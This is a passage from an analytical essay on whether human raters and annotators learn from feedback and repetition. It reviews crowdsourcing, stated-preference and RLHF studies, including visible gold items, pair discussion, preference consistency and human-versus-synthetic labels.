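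Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were more hopeful in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose quick decisions often turn out well. They agreed that experience produces skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the signs a person can see have a stable relationship with what they are judging. The person must also have a good opportunity to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

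Weather forecasters meet both conditions. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other studies, people who were 90% confident were right only about 70% of the time. A forecaster finds out within a day whether it rained, whereas a clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct.

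Feedback can also mislead. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments "kind" if they give clear, immediate feedback and "wicked" if their feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late. His best-known example is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and then took their illness as proof of his skill.

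Even with useful feedback, people learn more in some environments than in others. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to detect change*, asked people to judge from a series of signals whether the system producing them had changed. Each person completed 20 trials of ten periods in one of 12 environments. Performance improved on average, but the gains ranged from significant to almost none, depending largely on how consistent the feedback was and how uncertain the environment was. A study that used only one of these environments could therefore have found significant learning or almost none.

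### What can a rater learn without being corrected?

Raters who never find out which of their labels were wrong can still learn the guidelines and the range of items, and may notice when two of their own decisions conflict. But if they consistently apply a mistaken rule, they can't discover the mistake from the work alone. They will keep making the same error, though they will probably become faster and more confident.

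Feedback can also mislead raters if it covers only one kind of mistake. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes 20 posts and wrongly leaves up 20 others. The moderator hears about ten successful appeals against removals but nothing about the harmful posts left up, and may start to remove too little even though every correction was accurate.

Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment they ran with Tong that had a similar imbalance. People estimated demand for a product from past sales. When stock was left over, they could see exactly how much customers wanted, but when it sold out, they learned only that demand had been higher than supply. They came to underestimate average demand, even with training in the basic principles and a reward for accuracy.

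The material being rated also limits what feedback can achieve. If a fact-checker has too little information to settle a fifth of the yes-or-no claims and has to guess on those, their accuracy will average at most 90%, however many corrections they receive.

### Showing workers the right answers

Projects usually keep gold items hidden so they can measure raters without influencing them. A visible gold item looks like any other until the rater submits an answer, and then the rater sees the correct answer and a score.

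*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this with workers who drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. The score for a face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. A box twice as large as the correct one and containing all of it would score 50%, and a missed face scored zero. Scores fell as the number of faces rose, so the researchers also tried several other ways of encouraging careful work.

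| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 73.7% |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus for each correct face | 59.5% |
| Splitting up photographs, with faces marked from the answer key | 67.5% |
| Splitting up photographs, with faces marked by other workers | 71.7% |
| Several workers adding to the same photograph in turn | 55.6% |
| Visible gold, about one photograph in five | 75.5% |

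Visible gold was the only method that beat the ordinary task, though by just 1.8 points. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that this is statistically significant, but their test compared pieces of work rather than workers, and only 24 people did the ordinary task. If workers' own averages typically differ by about 8 points, two groups of 24 could easily differ by 2 points by chance. Each method also had a separate pool of workers, and the researchers don't say whether they assigned people at random.

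The timing of the feedback may be more informative than the averages. One version showed all the gold items at the start, and its average was also 75.5%, but quality declined as people continued, as it did in the ordinary task. Quality stayed steady when gold items appeared at regular intervals. It also stayed steady under a third schedule, which showed many gold items early and then gradually fewer. That schedule needed about 11 gold items over 100 photographs, compared with 20 for the regular schedule.

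Quality declined after the early feedback stopped, which suggests that the feedback worked largely by keeping people careful rather than by teaching a lasting skill. Workers had also been warned that they could lose access to future tasks if they did badly on the gold items, and we can't separate the effect of this warning from that of seeing the answers. Another group received a bonus for good work instead of the warning and did about equally well, but every group with visible gold had either the warning or the bonus.

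Workers could also leave at any time, and many in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this because they think the quality checks put off some workers. These departures may be good for a project, but they make it hard to rule out a selection effect.

The researchers then built a stronger version, which reached 79.3%. It displayed each worker's running score, paid bonuses at two levels and gave another gold item to anyone who had just failed one. It also blocked workers who failed three in a row and had a low average. Blocking alone could account for some of the gain. For example, if two of 24 workers score 40% and the rest 77%, the average is about 74%, and removing those two raises it to 77% without anyone learning anything. The improvement was greatest on photographs with many faces, which is consistent with people making more effort where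 it was most tempting to stop early.

Hettiachchi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gadiraju and others in which training with gold items improved performance by 5% and reduced the time taken by 40%, averaged over four kinds of task, including spam detection and judging sentiment. In one version, workers received training whenever they made a mistake, and every question had a known answer. Real projects can't correct people this often because they don't already know the answer to every question.

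### Does talking to another worker help?

Raters could also learn from each other, which would be cheaper than preparing gold items. *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) tested whether they do in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk. Workers first answered a question alone, then saw a partner's answer and had two minutes to discuss it in a chat room before giving a final answer.

Everyone did two tasks with a partner and four alone, but half did the paired tasks first and half did them last. Nobody knew the order in advance, so people couldn't choose the arrangement they preferred. Comparing the groups on the first two tasks showed whether discussion improved work on those tasks. Everyone did the middle two alone, so comparing the groups on these showed whether people who had already discussed two tasks had learned from it.

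Discussion improved the answers on all three kinds of task: telling Siberian huskies from malamutes, reading number plates and transcribing speech. In the dog task, a majority vote among people working alone was wrong for about 20% of the photographs, even with many voters. With discussion, this fell to about 10%. Adding voters can't remove an error that most of them share, but one person who notices the shape of a dog's ears can apparently change a partner's mind.

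Some of the benefit might have come from extra effort. People who knew they would be discussing a dog photograph spent 21 seconds on their first answer, compared with 16 seconds for people working alone. But before any discussion, people who expected one gave significantly better answers only in the transcription task. Most of the improvement came after the partners had talked.

When people went back to working alone, those who had discussed earlier items in pairs did no better on any of the three tasks than those who hadn't. Ho and Yin suspected two reasons. The later items might have required different knowledge, since one dog is recognisable by its eyes and another by its size, and no expert had told the pairs whether they were right.

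They therefore ran three more experiments, in which workers decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as protein. After their discussion, some workers received expert feedback on whether their answer was right and why.

| Later items on the same topic? | Expert feedback? | Workers | Did people who had discussed earlier items do better alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 386 | No significant difference (p = 0.84) |
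| No | Yes | 432 | No significant difference (p = 0.38) |
| Yes | Yes | 334 | Yes (p = 0.02) |

To test whether discussion had contributed to the one success, Ho and Yin gave expert feedback to another 494 workers, half of whom talked to a partner first. On the next two questions, workers who had received only feedback got 22.7% wrong, and those who had also talked to a partner got 27.3% wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that discussion helped. Ho and Yin conclude that the earlier gain probably came from the feedback.

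The chat records suggest that discussion taught so little because pairs could answer a question without learning the general point behind it. A pair might work out that peanut butter contains more protein than banana without realising that nuts are a good source of protein, so the next question, about peanut butter and cream cheese, would still be hard. The expert's explanation stated the general point directly.

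This evidence for feedback is encouraging but not strong. Ho and Yin made six comparisons of later independent work across both sets of experiments, and with that many, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as their best about 11% of the time. The comparisons that showed no effect are also imprecise. If about a quarter of answers were wrong, the experiment with 386 workers could measure the effect only to within about 6 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

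The experiments were also short, as Ho and Yin acknowledge. Workers had two discussions, then immediately answered two questions that tested what they had learned. Students who discuss questions in class throughout a semester do better in later tests they take alone, and raters who discussed their work for weeks might learn more too. But a worker who remembers an explanation for a few minutes may forget it by the next day.

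### Answers and explanations

Outcome feedback gives a rater the correct answer, but the rater must still work out why it is correct, which can take a long time when no rule is always right. Suppose a fact-checker is choosing between two rules for spotting false claims. The rules disagree on 30% of claims, and the better one is right on two-thirds of those, so switching to it would raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. The fact-checker would need to see the answers to about 32 disputed claims to be reasonably sure which rule is better. That would take about 107 gold items (claims with known answers), or more than 500 claims in total if one in five is gold.

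Even this estimate assumes that the fact-checker has thought of both rules and keeps a tally, and Brehmer's review gives little reason to expect people to do this. An expert could explain the better rule after the first mistake.

People can also learn from examples before they start. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Doroudi and others in which showing crowd workers an expert's examples was an effective way to train them for complex web searches. Ho and Yin cite the same experiment as evidence that workers can improve by checking other people's work. Workers who check a search see the whole attempt, including its mistakes, which a score alone would not show them.

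Larrick and Feiler give a more general reason to teach people before they practise. Medical students first learn what thousands of earlier studies found, then practise applying it while a more experienced doctor corrects them, rather than discovering treatments by trial and error with their own patients. For raters, good guidelines can serve as the textbook by recording how earlier teams settled difficult cases, and gold items can then provide the practice.

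Instruction that helps beginners may hinder experienced people. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of every visible feature, or from a list followed by the photograph. Only some of the listed features mattered for the diagnosis. Trainees were more accurate if they read the list before seeing the photograph, probably because it drew their attention to things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than when they examined the photograph in their usual way. A long checklist could help a new rater but distract an experienced one with details they had learned to ignore.

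Feedback can also improve a piece of work without improving the skill of the person who did it. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reports research by Dow and others in which expert feedback and self-assessment encouraged crowd workers to revise their writing. That may be enough for a buyer who wants better reviews or summaries, but testing whether the workers had learned would require removing the feedback and comparing their next attempts with those of workers who had never received any.

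### When the gold answers are wrong

If the requester's gold answers contain mistakes, raters who trust the feedback will learn those mistakes along with what the requester got right.

Suppose a project's guidelines say that a post isn't hateful merely because it quotes an insult, but the person who prepared the gold items forgot this rule and marked such posts as hateful. Posts like these make up 10% of the work. Before seeing any gold answers, 60% of raters label them correctly, and a majority vote of five independent raters gets about 68% of them right. All the raters then learn from the gold answers to label quoted insults as hateful, and the majority vote gets none right.

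Suppose quoted insults also make up 10% of the gold items. The average rater's score on them rises from 40% to 100%, which raises overall gold accuracy by 6 percentage points. Agreement between raters also rises, so both of the project's usual measures improve even though accuracy measured against the guidelines falls by 6 points.

Rules for removing weak raters would make the problem worse. In this example, a rater who kept following the guidelines would lose points on every quoted insult, and might lose bonuses or be blocked. Blocking these raters would leave the project with fewer people who could point out the mistake.

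Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves warn that the examples used in training or feedback can bias raters' later answers. This can happen even when every gold answer is correct. If half the gold posts are hateful but only a tenth of the real ones are, raters may come to expect hatred too often. Matching the real proportions does not always work best, though, because raters need enough examples of rare labels to learn them. In an experiment by Le and others on judging relevance, workers did best when the visible gold items were spread evenly across the possible labels.

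If a project has only a few gold items and uses them repeatedly, workers may also memorise the answers or share them through browser tools. Their scores will then rise even though their other labels are no more accurate.

Hettiachchi and colleagues assumed a single correct answer for each photograph and left out ambiguous faces, such as those of statues. They say making visible gold work with imperfect answers is still an open problem. They suggest letting workers report gold items that seem wrong, and testing methods that accept more than one answer. Workers who report a mistake should not lose pay while someone checks it, or they will have a reason to copy the gold answer instead of reporting it.

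A project can test whether raters are copying an expert's mistakes by having a second expert label some hidden items without seeing the first expert's answers. If raters increasingly match the first expert but not the second, they may be learning the first expert's habits. The 13-week meme project lacked this check, because the expert who gave the annotators feedback also supplied the labels that measured their progress. Some of the apparent fall in errors could therefore have come from annotators learning how that expert tended to label.

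For items that depend on taste, a second expert may have different preferences. Feedback can still teach raters to predict what the requester likes, which is useful if the requester wants a consistent house style. But if the goal is to learn which answers ordinary users prefer, the same feedback would replace the raters' preferences with the requester's.

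## Do people's preferences become more consistent with repetition?

Preferences can't be checked against a correct answer in the way that hate-speech labels can. A rater who prefers a brief answer to a detailed one hasn't made a mistake if brevity is what they want. Researchers can still check whether people make the same choice when they see the same options again. Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), who study surveys of consumer choice, call this temporal reliability and note that it assumes preferences are stable. A rater who has grown tired of cheerful openings may reject an answer in June that they liked in March, and both choices can reflect what they really preferred at the time.

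Even a stable preference doesn't always produce the same choice. A rater who picks a slightly preferred answer 75% of the time will make the same choice on two occasions only 62.5% of the time. A rater who picks it 95% of the time will make the same choice twice 90.5% of the time. Consistency therefore depends on how far apart the options are as well as on the rater.

### Discovered or constructed?

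The economist Charles Plott argued in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have coherent preferences but need practice to act on them. In his account, biases can affect people's choices in an unfamiliar situation, but with enough experience and enough reason to care about the result, they come to choose what they wanted all along. If this "discovered preference hypothesis" is right, a rater's later choices reflect their preferences more accurately than their early ones, and a project should trust the later ones more.

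On the rival view, people construct many preferences when someone asks for them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise decades of evidence for this. People may choose option A over option B but rate B higher on a scale. They also respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which are the same fact. Some answers may not reflect even a constructed preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to be answering without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

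Growing consistency is compatible with both views, because someone who makes up a preference during the first question can remember it and keep applying it. Suppose researchers ask two groups about the same broadband plan, first suggesting a price of £60 to one group and £20 to the other. Plott's hypothesis predicts that after many questions both groups will be willing to pay about the same amount, perhaps £35. If one group instead settles on £50 and the other on £25, their answers have become consistent but still depend on the price first suggested to them.

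An experiment by Bateman and others (2008), described in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), supports Plott's view. When people first put a price on something unfamiliar, their answers depended on the figures they had seen and on the form of the question. Both effects disappeared after several valuations. However, *Learning how to choose* cautions that a practice question can bias the choices that follow, so a worked example may influence raters' preferences as well as teach them the procedure.

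### Measuring consistency across a series of choices

In a choice experiment, economists ask people to choose repeatedly between options that differ in a few features, such as a 20-minute journey for £5 and a 30-minute journey for £4. The times and prices vary between tasks, so researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each. To test whether people become more consistent, they fit a logit model, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, and estimate a separate scale for each position in the sequence of tasks.

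The scale corresponds to the choice sharpness β. Researchers can estimate only relative scales, so they usually set the first to 1. If people choose the better of two options 73% of the time at a scale of 1, they would choose it 77% of the time at 1.23 and 62% at 0.5. A rising scale suggests learning, while a falling one suggests fatigue or boredom.

People can become more consistent without any change in what they appear to value. Economists calculate willingness to pay for a shorter journey by dividing the weight on time by the weight on money. If people's choices only become more consistent, the scale of the estimates rises, which multiplies both weights by the same amount and leaves the ratio unchanged.

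Hess and his co-authors estimated the scale at each position in five travel surveys from four countries. Each person saw the tasks in their own random order. The table gives the results for seven of the nine samples, using the simpler of two models.

| Sample | Choices per person | Scale at the last choice (first = 1) | Statistically different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta drivers, first sample | 8 | 1.00 | No |
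| Atlanta drivers, second sample | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta drivers, third sample | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| Rail travel and safety | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | Up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | Up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 | No |

The other two samples, both Australian, showed no steady decline either. Hess and colleagues found more signs of learning than of fatigue, but the gains were modest and uneven. Allowing the scale to change barely changed the estimated willingness to pay.

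They also fitted a separate model at each position, which lets the weights on time and money change as well as the scale. In the rail survey, people responded more strongly to time, cost and safety as they went on, though by different amounts. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering their true valuations, as Plott proposed. But people could equally have been constructing their valuations, since there is no independent measure of the true ones to compare the later answers with.

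### Learning the task or learning what you want

People might choose more consistently with repetition because they understand the questions better, which economists call institutional learning, or because they have worked out what they want, which is called preference learning. In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) tried to separate the two by asking people to make 16 choices between chicken breast fillets. The last eight choices offered the same options as the first eight, so differences between the tasks couldn't explain a change between the two halves.

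In a study by Carlsson and colleagues, choices were less random in the second half, and willingness to pay rose significantly for two of the four features. But nearly all of this change came from the first choice, which was much noisier than the rest. When they left it out, the differences in willingness to pay were no longer significant. They concluded that people had mostly learned how to do the task, and they found no sign of fatigue. In the later journal version, they describe the change in preferences more narrowly, as a difference in how people weighed price in the two halves.

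If institutional learning is this fast in a rating project, a developer could easily deal with it by discarding each rater's first few comparisons or using practice comparisons that don't count. There would also be little reason to expect steady improvement over the following months.

Other experiments found that consistency can change over a series of choices without steadily rising or falling. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, asked a large sample about improvements to tap water. Both what people chose and how random their choices were depended on a task's position and on what they had seen before it. Showing people the tasks in advance changed this pattern but did not remove it, so surprise can't fully explain it. Hess and colleagues report that in an earlier paper by the same team, which used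 16 choices, answers were least reliable in the middle of the sequence and most reliable at the end.

Day and Pinto Prades (2010), in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found that the order of the tasks affected people's choices. An option that costs £5 may look expensive after one that costs £2 and cheap after one that costs £10. This doesn't fit well with the idea that practice uncovers a fixed preference, because someone with plenty of experience of the task can still judge each offer against the last.

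### Evidence of fatigue

Some experiments found that people's choices deteriorated as they answered more questions. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people to choose between high-speed internet services. The quality of online answers declined during the survey, while people who answered by post stayed consistent. Those with a paper questionnaire may have taken breaks, or looked back at their earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The two groups were also made up of different people, who may not have been equally interested in the survey.

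The best-known evidence of fatigue is a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which the scale fell significantly over as many as 16 choices. Daly and two colleagues later found no such decline in the five travel surveys, and they suggest that people in the 1994 study may have become bored because they kept seeing the same options in new combinations. Raters who compare many answers from the same model could also become bored, since the answers often share a style even when the prompts differ.

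People can also learn at first and tire later. Hess and colleagues cite a study of route choice in which people became more consistent over the first nine tasks and less consistent after that, and another in which consistency began to fall after six. If the scale rises from 1 to 1.3 and then falls back to 1, comparing only the first and last tasks would show no change.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers model people's choices. Suppose half the people in a survey always take the faster route and the other half always take the cheaper one. Each person is perfectly consistent, but a researcher who fits one set of weights for time and cost to everyone would conclude that they were choosing at random. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, argue that such differences between people help to explain the mixed findings. In their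 data on choices about managing Polish forests, the apparent amount of learning or fatigue depends on how the model accounts for those differences, especially when the analysis covers few tasks.

In the Atlanta surveys, for example, the scale changed significantly in the second and third samples but not in the first when the model used one set of weights for everyone. When Hess and colleagues let the weights vary between people, allowing for changes in scale improved the fit significantly only in the first sample. The rises of 17% and 23% in the table are therefore weak evidence that individual drivers became more consistent.

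### When a rule of thumb looks like a clear preference

In the table, the scale for Danish non-commuters fell from 1 to 0.35 between the first choice and the second because a strong initial preference for the left-hand option quickly faded. The drop came too soon for fatigue to explain it. In the first task, this preference was so common that travel time had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. As it faded, their choices became harder to predict but more informative about how they valued time.

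A rule of thumb can also take over late in a job. Suppose a traveller would pay £12 to save an hour, so saving 10 minutes is worth £2 to them. They should then pay an extra £1 for a journey that is 10 minutes shorter. At first they usually do, with some hesitation, but later they get bored and always pick the cheaper journey. Their choices are now perfectly consistent, but a researcher would conclude that they value an hour at less than £6, when the true figure is £12.

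An estimate of the scale alone can't distinguish a traveller who always picks the lowest price from one who has learned what they want. Researchers can get better evidence by making the slower journey only a penny cheaper. The first traveller will still take it, but few people would after thinking about it. For raters, a comparable test would pair a short, correct answer with a long one that repeats itself.

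### Conflicting scores in RLHF data

Choice experiments usually involve familiar things such as journeys and food, while raters often judge less familiar ones, such as whether a chatbot's answer to a political question is fair. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two collections of such judgements. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points.

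| Dataset | Conflicting pairs | Median annotator's share of conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

The median PRISM annotator therefore gave conflicting scores on more than half of their similar pairs, although only a fifth of all pairs conflicted. Both can be true if a few people contributed many pairs and were mostly consistent. For example, if one person gives conflicting scores on 5 of 100 pairs and two others do so on 3 of 5 each, the median rate is 60% but the overall rate is 10%. The median is also imprecise if it is based on people with only a handful of pairs each.

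Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 PRISM pairs, which is harder to reconcile with the overall rate. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by at least 59 points on average. Yet the 44 pairs in that fifth with identical prompts, answers and models differed by only 35. The headline figure of 56.4% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

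### Do similar prompts deserve equal scores?

Two prompts can share most of their words but differ in an important way. For example, a question about mixing vinegar with baking soda resembles one about mixing vinegar with bleach, but only the second mixture gives off a poisonous gas. Even when two prompts mean the same thing, a rater should score their answers differently if one is better.

The overall PluriHarms figure has a serious problem, because most of the comparisons behind it were between prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be unequally harmful. The figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, and the four unequal pairs supplied 392 of the 673 comparisons. A rater who scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would have understood the difference, but would still count as inconsistent.

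The three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent provide a fairer test. The two scores differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. It's hard to see how both scores could reflect that person's considered view.

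PRISM's 44 identical cases are also real conflicts. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first as a non-attitude, because there is nothing in a routine greeting to have an opinion about. They class the second as a constructed preference, because the annotator could reasonably have seen the answer as balanced or as evasive.

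They put 25 of the 44 cases in the first class and 14 in the second. These counts cover only the conflicts, so we can't use them to estimate how often annotators lack a preference across all repeated ratings. The researchers also report that the type of content strongly predicted the class, but this is partly true by definition, since they used the content to tell the two classes apart.

A rater with erratic scores can still make useful comparisons. If a rater's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, 56.4% of repeat scores will differ from the original by 15 points or more. The rater would still choose the better of two answers about 94% of the time if it deserved 40 more points, but only about 65% of the time if it deserved 10 more.

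Removing the least consistent annotators may not solve the problem. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Leaving out the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. But the scale stops at 100, so someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible average. A consistency filter could therefore favour people who apply this blunt rule over those who weigh each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

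### Testing whether raters settle down

These figures measure how inconsistent annotators were, not whether they became more consistent with practice. The repeat-labelling experiments by Abercrombie and colleagues cannot show a change either, because two rounds of labels give only one measurement of consistency.

Showing raters the same comparisons a third time would give a second measurement of self-agreement, but they might agree with themselves more only because they remembered the items better after seeing them twice. A developer could avoid this by using two sets of comparisons and showing each set only twice. Raters would see one set in weeks 1 and 3 and the other in weeks 9 and 11, and a random half of the raters would see the sets in the opposite order. If self-agreement were higher on the later set, even when the two answers switched sides between showings, raters would have become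 more consistent for some reason other than memory or position.

The developer could also vary the practice examples raters start with, to find out whether they had discovered a preference or constructed one. Half could begin with examples in which the better answer is short, and half with examples in which it is long. If the two groups still preferred different lengths in week 11, their consistency would reflect the examples they started with.

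## Does feedback improve over the life of an AI training project?

A developer that buys comparisons for months could run tests like these on its own raters, but developers publish very little about how their raters perform over time. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on practitioners' accounts and a few experiments that resemble RLHF.

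### What developers have made public

Older projects disclosed some of their methods. OpenAI released the instructions it wrote for the raters behind InstructGPT (2022), and Meta reported collecting the data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages, but we can't tell from either disclosure whether any rater got better.

The clearest sign of progress developers look for is a better model. In a typical six-week contract, Lambert writes, teams hope that the new data will be visibly improving the model by week 4 or 5, though a team doing this for the first time may see no meaningful gain. The model can improve without the raters improving, because by week 5 it has learned from five weeks of labels instead of one. If the weekly batches are equal in size and accuracy, the random error in a reward model's estimates after five weeks will be roughly 45% of what it was after the first.

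It would be fairer to compare a model trained on only the first week's labels with one trained on only the fifth week's. Even then, the instructions, the workforce and the model that wrote the answers may have changed between the two weeks. Data companies plan their workers' time weeks or months ahead, so a buyer who extends a contract may not get the same people. Lambert describes batches, not individual raters, so his account can't separate learning from selection effects.

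A finished dataset can also hide real improvement. Suppose 60% of comparisons meet the buyer's standard in the first week and 90% do in the fifth, and the buyer discards the rest. The remaining comparisons from the two weeks will look about equally good.

To let outsiders check whether feedback improves, a developer could release every judgement, including the discarded ones, with an anonymous ID for the rater, the date, the version of the instructions and the name of the model that wrote each answer. Researchers could then follow the same raters from week to week. They would still have to account for the later comparisons, which may be harder.

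### Why the comparisons get harder

Developers prefer "on-policy" data, meaning comparisons between answers from the model they are training or a closely related one. As that model improves, both answers in each pair get better. Early on, one answer may be sensible while the other misses the point of the question, but later both may be good and the rater has to choose on finer details. Lambert gives an example from an earlier version of ChatGPT, which showed him two answers so close in content that the developer would have learned little from his choice.

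In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater chooses correctly depends on the rater's choice sharpness, β, multiplied by the gap in value between the two answers. If a rater's β rises from 1 to 1.5 during a project while the typical gap falls from 1 to 0.5, the product falls from 1 to 0.75, so the rater becomes less likely to choose correctly on a typical pair.

| | Early pairs (gap of 1) | Later pairs (gap of 0.5) |
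|---|---|---|
| Rater at the start (β = 1) | 73% correct | 62% correct |
| Same rater later (β = 1.5) | 82% correct | 68% correct |

The rater has improved on both kinds of pair, but the project's data include only the top-left and bottom-right figures, so the rater appears to have declined from 73% to 68%. To keep scoring 73% on the later pairs, the rater would have needed a β of 2, double the original.

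Agreement between raters is misleading in the same way. Two raters like this one, making independent errors, would agree on 61% of pairs at the start and 56% at the end. A developer could find the real trend by setting aside a random sample of the early pairs and first showing them to the raters in the final week. The two raters would agree on 70% of those pairs.

Mistakes on later pairs also lose less value. At the start, the rater picks the worse answer 27% of the time and each mistake loses 1 unit of value, so the average loss is 0.27 per comparison. By the end, the rater picks the worse answer 32% of the time, but each mistake loses only 0.5 units, so the average loss is 0.16.

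The gap could grow instead of shrinking if the developer moves on to harder prompts, where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails completely. Raters may also react to changes unrelated to the quality of an answer. For example, Lambert notes that people can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, so a new version that replies at a different speed might get different ratings for the same text.

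### Ten rounds of human labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, recorded how human labels changed while a model learned from them to control a simulated two-legged figure. The researchers trained the figure separately to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, people watched 200 pairs of short videos and chose the better example of the task. They could also call the pair a tie or say they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became its label. The researchers used 100 of the labelled pairs from each round to update a reward model, which they then used to train the figure until the next round.

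They also trained figures on synthetic labels, which came from a short program that always picked the video with the higher score on a hand-written reward function for the task. By that standard, the labels contained no errors. The table gives each figure's performance as a fraction of the performance of a figure trained directly on the hand-written reward.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
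|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Synthetic | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Figures trained on human labels did better than those trained on synthetic labels after the first round, about as well for most of the labelling period, and worse after it. The first comparison is the cleanest because both kinds of label described the same videos. Human labels trained better figures in that round even though they matched the synthetic labels on only 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Metcalf and colleagues think that ties explain this. The figure was mostly flailing at that stage, and people often said that neither video was better.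 The program that produced the synthetic labels always chose one video as better, so the reward model learned that trivial differences mattered. The running scores deserve less weight because the figure trained on the hand-written reward had probably barely begun to run by then.

Metcalf and colleagues interpret the later results as a sign that people struggle to guide the figure once its behaviour is close to the target. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the gap opened after the last round of labelling, while training continued for another 310,000 steps with a reward model built from all ten rounds. A flaw in that reward model could have come from an early round as easily as from a late one.

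The labels don't fit the explanation well either. In the last two rounds, human labels matched the program's less often for walking, as the explanation predicts, but slightly more often for standing and running. Yet standing had the largest gap in final performance, with a score of 0.61 using human labels and 0.96 using synthetic ones. After the first round, the two kinds of label also applied to different videos, because the figures had learned different movements. A cleaner test would use human labels for the first five rounds and synthetic labels for the last five, then reverse the order.

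Agreement between people increased over the ten rounds. Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the choices had become easier, possibly because more pairs contained one clearly better video. This is hard to reconcile with their view that labelling became more challenging, but both could be true if people found it easy to tell walking from falling and hard to tell good walking from very good walking.

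Easier pairs could explain the whole rise in agreement. If people had only two options and every pair had the same gap in value, a kappa of 0.1 would mean that each person picked the better video about 66% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 about 84%. A gap 2.5 times as large would produce that rise even if people's β never changed. Here the pairs came from a store of the figure's past behaviour, so a late pair could compare a recent success with an old failure. Two answers from the same version of a language model are less likely to differ so much.

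High agreement wasn't a good guide to useful labels. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs. The reward model may have been able to learn almost as much from a few of the obvious, high-agreement pairs as from all 100. On running, high-agreement pairs did slightly better than random pairs (1.08 against 1.01). The pairs with the least agreement did worst on all three tasks.

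Even having 50 people label each pair didn't prevent a shared mistake. In the example Metcalf and colleagues show, the figure trained with human labels to walk is running instead, with both feet off the ground.

We can't tell from the experiment whether individuals improved, because its 2,033 participants could join or leave at any time. They made an average of 138 judgements each, with a range of 1 to 1,897. The people who labelled the last round may have had more practice than those who labelled the first, or they may have been different people.

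### When the model becomes more persuasive

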